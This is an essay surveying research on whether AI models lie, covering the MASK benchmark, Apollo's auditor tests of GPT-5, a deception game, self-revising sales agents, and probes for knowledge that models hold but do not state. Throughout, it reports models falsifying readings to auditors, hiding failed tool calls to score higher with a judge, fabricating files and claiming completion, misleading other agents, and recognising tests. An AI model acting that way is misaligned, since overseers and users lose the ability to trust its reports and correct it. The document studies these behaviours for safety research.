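Greater capability makes lies more likely to work, but it also reduces the need for them. At a true success rate of 0.6, a skilful deceiver gains 0.38 from lying and a less skilful one gains 0.20. If the progress that made the agent more skilful also raises its success rate to 0.9, its gain from lying falls to 0.095, which is less than the less skilful deceiver gained at 0.6. Developers may not see this benefit, because they tend to give more capable agents harder tasks, where the success rate may be no higher than before.

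More worryingly, training with the same fine of 3 would teach the clumsy agent to report its failures and the skilful one to hide them. At that level, hiding a failure yields more reward than reporting it only if hiding works more than 75% of the time. Developers who tested the rule on the clumsy agent would conclude that it worked.

A judge who knew exactly how often the agent hid its failures could remove the incentive to hide them. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and hides 95% of its failures (d = 0.95), 98% of its logs are clean, but only 0.60/0.98, or 61%, of those reflect a real success. A judge who valued each clean log at 0.61 would give the agent an average of 0.98 × 0.61 = 0.60, the same as it would get by reporting every failure. Lang and colleagues prove this in general but call it unrealistic, because the judge would need to know the agent's policy precisely.

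They also tried a more practical correction, in which the training procedure accounts for what the judge can't see. It produced the best policy in three of four small tests. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because the judge's choices didn't contain enough information to show how bad hiding them was.

An agent can do all this without understanding the judge. A simple agent could learn by trial and error to suppress error messages because attempts without them scored higher, and some agents that misreport failed tool calls may have learned to do so this way. An agent that can model the judge can also work out a way to hide failures that it never tried in training. The mathematics is a reason to expect deception from a capable agent, but it doesn't show how often real models deceive.

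### MASK: separating belief from statement

On TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, larger language models at first scored lower because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Even larger models later reversed the trend, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark*. Neither trend shows whether models became more or less honest, since TruthfulQA measures only whether their answers are true.

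MASK compares what a model states with what it believes. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Researchers ask the model about the proposition in a neutral way, three times. For yes/no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
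2. They give the model a prompt that creates pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
3. A second language model works out which side of the proposition each answer takes, and a program compares them.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Evasive replies and false statements from a model with no stable belief don't count. The automatic labels matched human labels in 86.4% of the 150 cases that Ren and colleagues checked.

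Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more and lie more. The Spearman correlation between training compute and score was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. This measure compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so a model with little knowledge can score well by having few beliefs to contradict. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, leaves out evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief.

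| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

The smallest Qwen model has the best honesty score of the five, 84.6%, mainly because it rarely took a clear position on a question where it also held a belief. Counting only definite answers corrects for this, but the share that were lies still rises from about half to about two thirds as the Qwen models get larger. The trend doesn't hold between developers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most accurate of the five and lied in the smallest share of its definite answers.

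Ren and colleagues found something similar when they removed the cases with no belief. The correlation between honesty and computing power weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies at least once in ten attempts. In their forum post announcing the work, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

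They attribute the differences between models largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. In a separate test, they asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest outcomes more lied less on MASK.

MASK gives fairly good evidence that models know their statements are false. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. The evidence about motive is weaker, because the prompt supplies the motive. According to Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, some prompts directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't believe, including about half of those on disinformation. A model that complies is dishonest, but it may be following instructions rather than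 pursuing a goal of its own.

### Later scores

By September 2025, honesty scores on Scale AI's leaderboard ranged from about 43% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, while an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. More reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 72% to 82%, but o3-mini scored 50% at its lowest reasoning setting and 47% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

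The forum post *Smarter models lie less* interprets the leaderboard in the opposite way to Ren and colleagues, although it also objects that the score rewards evasion. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026), a single researcher's preview of full runs on seven newer models, suggests that neither interpretation fits every model. Accuracy still rose with computing power. Most of the new models followed the earlier downward trend in honesty, but two were far more honest than the trend predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview doesn't name these two, and estimates of the computing power behind closed models are partly guesswork.

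Honesty also varies among models from a single developer. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its most capable model when it appeared in April 2026, scored 95.4% on MASK. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, as the first section described. Honesty rose and then fell while the models kept getting more capable, so choices in training explain the pattern better than capability does.

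### The same model with different training

Results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, separate the two influences more directly. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. In one test, the model takes a measurement and reports it to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Researchers gave the model a goal in its instructions, and in some runs told it that nothing else mattered.

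Apollo compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model, and with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 that lacks the usual safety training.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading, ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False reading, strongly worded goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Covert actions, average over 24 test environments | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |

Both versions of GPT-5 probably have much the same knowledge of the world, so the gap between 3% and 93% is mostly an effect of training. The strongly worded goal raised GPT-5's rate from 3.4% to 21% without changing its knowledge. The comparison with o3 doesn't show a simple effect of capability either, because GPT-5 falsified more readings than o3 but took covert actions about half as often overall.

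This test provides stronger evidence of intent than MASK does, because Apollo could read the model's reasoning. When GPT-5 lied under the strongly worded goal, it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. It also repeated the false reading to the auditor in 18% of runs. With the ordinary goal, its reasoning was more confused, and in one case it invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature. The researchers gave GPT-5 the goal it lied to achieve, so the test can't show whether it would have formed such a goal itself.

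### Four Bridges

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) removed the pressure to lie and observed what models did with private information. Their Minecraft-based game has four rooms and four players, each controlled by a different model. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one player knows which room that is.

The players exchange messages for 35 seconds, and for the next 35 seconds they can also vote for a room. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two players who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. A player in the death room loses a point. The informed player can try to get a food room to itself by keeping the secret, or by warning the others and agreeing who goes where.

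Each of eight models played the informed role 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73% of runs overall, but individual rates varied widely:

- Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the others in every run.
- Claude Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three Claude models, did so in 59%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT models, did so in 90%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle one, in 6%.

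More capable models were not more honest within either family, and the difference between Sol and Terra is probably too large for capability to explain.

In Four Bridges, Opus 5 suggested the death room to another player in 90% of runs. This is surprising because the model did well on other tests. Anthropic reports that it lied on MASK slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than every other model in the comparison.

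Much of the difference comes from what each test counts. MASK counts false statements. Casey and colleagues also count silence and misleading suggestions, because both leave the other players with a false or incomplete picture. An informed player made a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 ordinary runs, so by MASK's standard the models hardly lied. A rule against false statements would not prevent most of the behaviour that Casey and colleagues counted.

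Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. It fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal had a substantial effect only on Opus 5, whose rate fell to 76%. Most models therefore responded much more to what the other players knew than to how badly those players might be hurt.

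This fits the idea that deception depends on a model of other people's beliefs, but a simpler explanation is that the other players now appeared to ask more often who had the information, which left the informed player to answer or deny having it. Most models answered, but the number of runs with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. Nearly all the false statements were denials of having the information.

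An informed player that proposes the death room is probably not just confused, because its instructions give the room's location. But the instructions also set players the goal of maximising their scores and describe the informed player's knowledge as secret, so a model may treat misdirection as part of the game, like a bluff in poker. Casey and colleagues accept that dishonesty is a rational strategy here and that models may take harm less seriously in a game than in real use. The results show that a model will mislead others for its own score without being told to, but not that it would mislead a user.

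One further experiment tests Chen and colleagues' claim that deception is inseparable from intelligence. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model with public weights, deceived the others in 86% of runs. When Casey and colleagues adjusted its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, deception fell to 0% at the strongest setting. Separate honesty training reduced it to 6%. Neither change measurably damaged the model's ability to play. This is one model in one game, but the result should not happen if the claim is true.

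### Evolving Deception

If honesty depends so much on training, an agent that revises its own behaviour might become less honest. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested this in a simulated market where two agents compete for a contract. Each agent has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client chooses between them using only what they say, and an auditor that can see the profiles then counts false claims. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor.

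After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this evolution, though the agent revises the instructions only once and the model's parameters do not change.

All six models won more contracts afterwards and made false claims in a larger share of their turns. When its instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to winning 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception because deception helps them win.

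Their data support a weaker conclusion. All six models were already deceptive before any revision, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of these sessions. Agents may also have learned to write better bids in ways unrelated to lying. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise their instructions towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract.

They also report that deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones in nine new markets, with Qwen3-Max winning 100% after guidance towards deception and 67% after guidance towards honesty. But this compares two kinds of partly deceptive strategy, because the strategies guided towards honesty still involved false claims. Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five separate false claims per session after that guidance, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision.

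More reasoning ability did not produce better deceivers here. When agents had permission to deceive, GPT-5, a reasoning model, used false claims in 86% of its turns after revision and won 46% of contracts. Qwen3-Max, which Ying and colleagues class as a non-reasoning model, used them in 82% and won 56%. The client was the same fairly weak model throughout, so extra skill at deception may have made little difference.

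Ying and colleagues also examined the agents' private reflections to see whether the false claims were deliberate. After unguided revision, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns, and all the agents recognised their own false claims when asked. After guidance towards deception, Gemini recognised only 67% of its false claims. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but the agents may have considered exaggeration normal salesmanship. The reflections are good evidence that agents chose to mislead the client in order to win, although winning was the only aim they had been given.

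### Recognising a test

Situational awareness, one of the abilities on Chen and colleagues' list, could distort all these measurements. A model that behaves honestly only when it recognises a test would look more honest as it got better at recognising tests.

Newer Opus models are better at recognising real use. In its document on Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked models to tell records of real use from artificial copies. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 5 95%. The institute says it therefore can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests reflects behaviour in real use.

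It is less clear whether models use this ability to hide dishonesty. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 reasoned in 14% of runs that someone was testing its alignment. Those runs contained slightly fewer covert actions overall, but that was because the environments differed from one another, and the relationship disappeared within most of them. In one environment, however, GPT-5 broke rules covertly more often when it had recognised the test. This analysis covers only what the model wrote in its reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

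## Do models know things they do not say?

If a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't write this in its reasoning, nobody can tell by reading its output. MASK would not detect this either, because the benchmark infers a model's beliefs from the answers it gives when nothing pressures it to lie.

How often language models fail to state facts they have matters to all four positions. If this is rare, most of their false statements come from gaps in their information about the world, and grounding is the obvious remedy. If it is common, many false statements will remain even after grounding improves that information.

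### A board game learned from lists of moves

A model can only withhold a representation of the world if it has one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for one in a small network that had learned Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any line of opposing discs they trap between two of their own. The network's training data consisted only of lists of moves, such as "E3, D6", from 20 million random games, and included neither the board nor the rules.

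After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, which suggests that the network had not just memorised games.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, was wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe classified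 one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to compute the board from traces of the moves, so the probing result may not show that the network itself represents the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by finding that a linear probe works well if it classifies squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network had organised the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so the first linear probes had used the wrong categories.

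*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports the second result but not the first linear probes. Garg calculated how accurately one could guess the board by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. This method gets 80% of squares right, so a linear black-or-white probe that scores 74% is no evidence that the model represents the board. The mine-or-yours probe scores 99%, against 81% for the same method.

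In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples. But in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello models new tasks and found that they did not use the board layout to generalise, although they had made legal moves almost 100% of the time.

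### Good directions from a bad map

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. It describes a hypothetical version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

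"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests that are stricter than checking whether a model's next step is valid. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations. Models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route, but did badly on the stricter tests. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The models' route planning broke down when they were forced to take detours.

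Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the internal activity of one of these models, trained on random journeys, although such models seem to make good predictions from a false picture of the world. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. The map also affected the model's moves. In 200 test scenes, they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, and the model chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection.

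The model made these errors because it used its map unreliably. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides of a kind rare in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The model then proposes a turn that is legal at that wrong intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

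The original diagnosis of a poor map still fits two other taxi models, which learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes and so saw less varied journeys. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections passed the same test.

The taxi model trained on random journeys had no one to mislead and nothing to gain from an illegal turn, yet its output often failed to match an accurate internal map. This would lower h, the share of answers that match belief in the first section's arithmetic, without any dishonesty in the ordinary sense. A gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is therefore not enough to show concealment.

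### How to build and test a truth probe

An Othello board has a known state for every square. Truth is harder to probe, but the basic method is the same:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run the language model on each one and record its activity at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. Find weights, w, and a constant, c, that make p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
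4. Test the probe on statements that were not used to train it.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that a probe trained to detect truthfulness on one or a few datasets may learn accidental features of those datasets instead. For example, if most of the false statements contained the word "not", a probe could score well by detecting that word.

Garg's remedy is to measure what the text alone gives away. A simple classifier that sees only words and sequences of letters sets a floor, and the probe's result is the share of the remaining distance that it covers:

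share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to truth probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. On statements that compare two numbers, the text classifier was already 97–99% accurate, so a high score from a probe showed almost nothing. The result was very different when both were trained on number comparisons and tested on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. The text classifier scored 49%, no better than chance, and the probe scored 97%. With a ceiling of 100%, the share recovered is

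(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

Probes trained on statements about cities also worked on negated statements about translations, with accuracies of 96–99% against a baseline of 50%. This is good evidence that language models represent something that tracks truth across subjects. Probes that seemed to read a user's age, gender or education from a model's activity did much worse on the same comparison. They scored 94–98%, but predictions from the words of the conversations alone scored 92–98%.

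### A probe without labels

People can mislabel statements as true or false, and they can't label statements whose truth nobody knows. In "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to use logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be, so they looked for a direction in the model's activity along which the two have opposite truth values.

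Let p⁺ be the probe's probability for a statement and p⁻ its probability for the negation. Training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. The method influenced much of the later work, but many features besides truth pass its test. Take the statement "lightning can strike the same place twice":

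| What the probe tracks | p⁺, "can strike twice" | p⁻, "cannot strike twice" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The popular saying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that tracks popular opinion, or the beliefs of a character in the prompt, has a perfect score because both take one side of each question, as the truth does. Training the probe will tend to find whichever of these features stands out most in the model's activity. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues make this objection in "Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" (2023), and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raise related doubts in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models".

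Labelled probes face a version of the same objection. Everyone agrees that Paris is in France, so a probe trained on such statements could be detecting either what is true or what people would say. In the second case, the probe has found a human simulator, as a feature inside the model instead of a separate reporter. Transfer to new subjects doesn't show which of the two the probe detects, since informed people would answer those questions correctly too.

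### Models that make mistakes for Bob

One way to study this question is to create models that are known to give different answers from the ones they could have given. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They built 12 datasets for this and tested whether probes could recover the right answer when the prompt contained "Bob".

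They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.4 when Bob appeared, recovering 89% of the gap would raise the 0.4 to about 0.85 (0.4 + 0.89 × 0.5).

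The figure was 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe, which are the questions where overseers would most need it. A separate method, which looked for unusual internal activity instead of reading off the answer, detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

The models' output was wrong, so the probes were not just reading what the models were about to say, which answers one form of the objection. But a competent person would also have given the correct answers, so the experiment can't distinguish a representation of the truth from the model's representation of an expert's opinion. The models had also learned to make errors in response to a single name, which may have left their original knowledge unusually intact.

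### Facts that a model ranks first but never states

Ordinary models also have more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs.

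The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates an answer or calls it true when asked, or internal, taken from a probe of the model's internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

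| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

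The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers first.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

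Most of this knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers chose the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

The result is strong evidence that a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance, at least in models of this size. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers and the external scores were not. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what a good answer looks like, although the researchers kept the test facts out of its training data.

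Nothing here suggests that Gemma was hiding the bus maker. Hidden knowledge of this kind is more like failing to recall a word one knows than like lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined similar disagreements, such as a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer while a probe indicates "no". Most occurred when the probe or the model was uncertain. The study attributes many of the disagreements to the model using different internal routes to judge a statement and to produce an answer, not to an intention to say something false.

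### Models trained to keep a secret

Concealment requires a model that uses a fact while denying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- Another follows an instruction that reaches it in encoded form, but refuses to reveal the instruction.
- The third gives advice that assumes the user is a man, or in another version a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender.

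A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. As a baseline, it saw only a prompt and the secret-keeping model's reply. The researchers then gave it extra evidence, either from questioning that model in unusual ways or from reading its internal activity. With the best methods of questioning, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. These methods were much less effective with the secret word, which training had suppressed very strongly.

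Reading internal activity also helped in most tests, but less. In a control experiment, the same kind of evidence from the original model, which had no secret, gave almost no benefit. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. One reason for the weaker results is that the secret may not be active when a model refuses a direct question, in which case a probe can't detect it.

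This experiment also shows how artificial training can mislead researchers. In an earlier version, two of the model types were trained almost entirely on material related to their secret. This left such strong traces in their activity that internal methods looked unrealistically effective. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They warn that secrets acquired through longer, more ordinary training may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find.

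### A reviewer inside the model

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a model to review itself, an alternative to reading its activity from outside. They added a small set of parameters, called an adapter, that stays off while the model answers a user. Once the answer is complete, they switch the adapter on, and the altered model reports whether it did anything wrong. The report can't influence the answer, so developers can make the reviewer as strict as they like.

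It was trained on reviews that another AI model wrote of answers given under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged bad behaviour. That model knew which instructions had produced each answer. The researchers hoped this extra information would discourage the reviewer from simply predicting what an outsider would say about the text.

They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that mention countries' populations, even when irrelevant. Half the test answers showed one of these biases.

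| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The trained model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The second row is the more informative baseline because the first model had specifically learned never to confess. Ordinary Llama had no information about the invented biases and could only go by what looked odd in the text. The difference of about 24 percentage points suggests that the adapter drew on knowledge inside the trained model, and some of its reviews named the exact bias. But ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, so part of the difference may come from the adapter's practice at reviewing.

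Dietz and colleagues tried to separate inside knowledge from surface clues in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, by pairing answers with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the reviewer had been trained on its own model's answers, and by 4.5 points when it had been trained on another model's. The second reviewer could have no memory of the reasoning behind the answers, so Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to inside knowledge. By this rough estimate, about half the effect came from surface clues.

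The knowledge may also be more about the model's habits than about a particular answer. Overall accuracy fell to between 84.8% and 87.3% in a stricter version of the method, where the adapter could affect only what came after the answer and so left the original internal activity unchanged.

The method did badly at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, there was no hidden knowledge for the reviewer to report, and these hallucinations need a different remedy.

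### Signals before a false report

The experiments with trained secrets do not show whether anything similar happens when an agent misreports its work unprompted. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B agents on tasks they could not complete properly because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Some agents reported the problem, but others guessed, substituted another source or fabricated a file, then presented the task as complete.

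The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half honest and half deceptive, and tested it on 500 more. For each run, they identified the first step that revealed whether the run would be honest or deceptive, and they used only internal activity from before that step. The detector predicted that each new run would belong to the group it resembled more closely.

The detector's AUROC was 89.4% when it could use everything up to the decisive step and 90.4% when it had to ignore the seven steps before that one. This doesn't necessarily mean that earlier evidence is better, because the second figure covers only longer runs. Detectors averaged 51.2% after one step, which is close to chance, and 80.0% after ten. The agents therefore do not seem to have started their tasks intending to deceive anyone.

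The researchers then pushed the internal activity of suspicious runs towards the pattern typical of honest ones. Of 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest. But 13 of the 48 honest runs that the method wrongly flagged became deceptive. Across the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 71.6%.

This shows that the internal pattern affects behaviour, but not that it represents an intention to deceive. It could instead reflect something like persistence after a failure, which makes both improvisation and false reports more likely. Li, Guo and colleagues labelled runs by what agents did, not by what they intended. They also give no comparison with a classifier that reads only the agent's text up to the same point, so it is unclear how much a person reading the log could have predicted.

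### Concealment that researchers did not create

Many of these results come from models that researchers altered to misreport something. Such models may be easier to expose than a model that learned to conceal things in some other way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese language models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly.

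The researchers tested the models on 90 questions, selected from 960 generated by another AI model, and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts. In ten ordinary attempts at each question, the smaller of their two main models gave 26% of the facts. After they trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The new training data contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. Simpler methods that changed only the model's input also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1.

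The censored models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a reply as another model's work and asked the censored model whether it was accurate, it judged nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes could also detect false replies, although in the larger model they were less accurate than asking the model directly. The researchers had trained these probes on pairs in which the statement was the same but the instructions asked for accurate information in one case and inaccurate information in the other.

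These findings largely answer the objection about artificial secrets, but partly confirm it. One questioning method had exposed most of the secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' models, but it made the censored models less honest than ordinary questioning did. No method eliminated false answers. Training on ordinary conversation also made the models more truthful, which suggests that some methods work by weakening the censorship rather than by giving the model a stronger tendency to be honest.

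Developers deliberately trained these models to censor. A model that learned to hide failures because hiding them earned higher scores might store what it knows differently. But the censored models show that a released language model can hold facts, use them to judge a statement, and still assert the opposite. More grounding in those facts would not have fixed their answers.

### When the state is not in words

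A model's picture of the world may be harder to read if it isn't in language. Researchers could read the Othello and taxi networks only because they already had the true board and the true street map to compare with the internal activity. The first linear probes for Othello still failed, because they were trained to detect black and white pieces when the network represented them as "mine" and "yours". Reading a video predictor requires guessing the right categories for every concept and having labelled examples of each.

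A language model is more convenient because people can ask it something new without building a probe first. The censored models judged their own replies when asked an ordinary written question, and Dietz and colleagues' reviewer could describe its biases when asked a general question about its training. V-JEPA 2 could answer in words only through an attached language model, which has the usual problems of a reporter.

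However, a network trained only on video has not learned to predict what people write, so a probe for the position of a cup is less likely to pick up popular opinion about the cup by mistake. Such a network is harder to question, but it may offer some protection against this kind of wrong answer, at least until a reporter trained on human text is used to relay its answers to the user.

People can also read the working of models that reason in text, but this helps only as long as the text shows what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. For a fair comparison, researchers would train a video predictor and a text-reasoning model on the same events, hide some of those events from the questioner, and count how many the questioner could recover from each model.

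## What tool use does to false statements and false reports

Tool use is the best-tested form of grounding because it leaves a written record, whereas researchers have to infer what a network represents internally. When an agent runs a search or opens a file, the log records the request and the result, so anyone with the log can compare the agent's statements with the information it received.

An agent with tools can still make a false statement about the world, such as giving the wrong date for a battle. It can also give a false report of its own work, such as claiming to have checked the date on a page that never loaded. A working search engine supplies the correct date, but it does much less to prevent the false report, because the agent has already received an error message showing that the page didn't load.

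### How a search result enters an answer

A model with a search tool typically works as follows:

1. The model writes a query.
2. Software outside the model runs the query and collects the results.
3. The software adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model is working from.
4. The model searches again, opens a page or writes its answer, predicting each word from the context and from what it learned in training.

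Companies often use a similar method, called retrieval-augmented generation, with their own documents. The software splits the documents into passages, finds the passages most similar to the question and adds those to the context.

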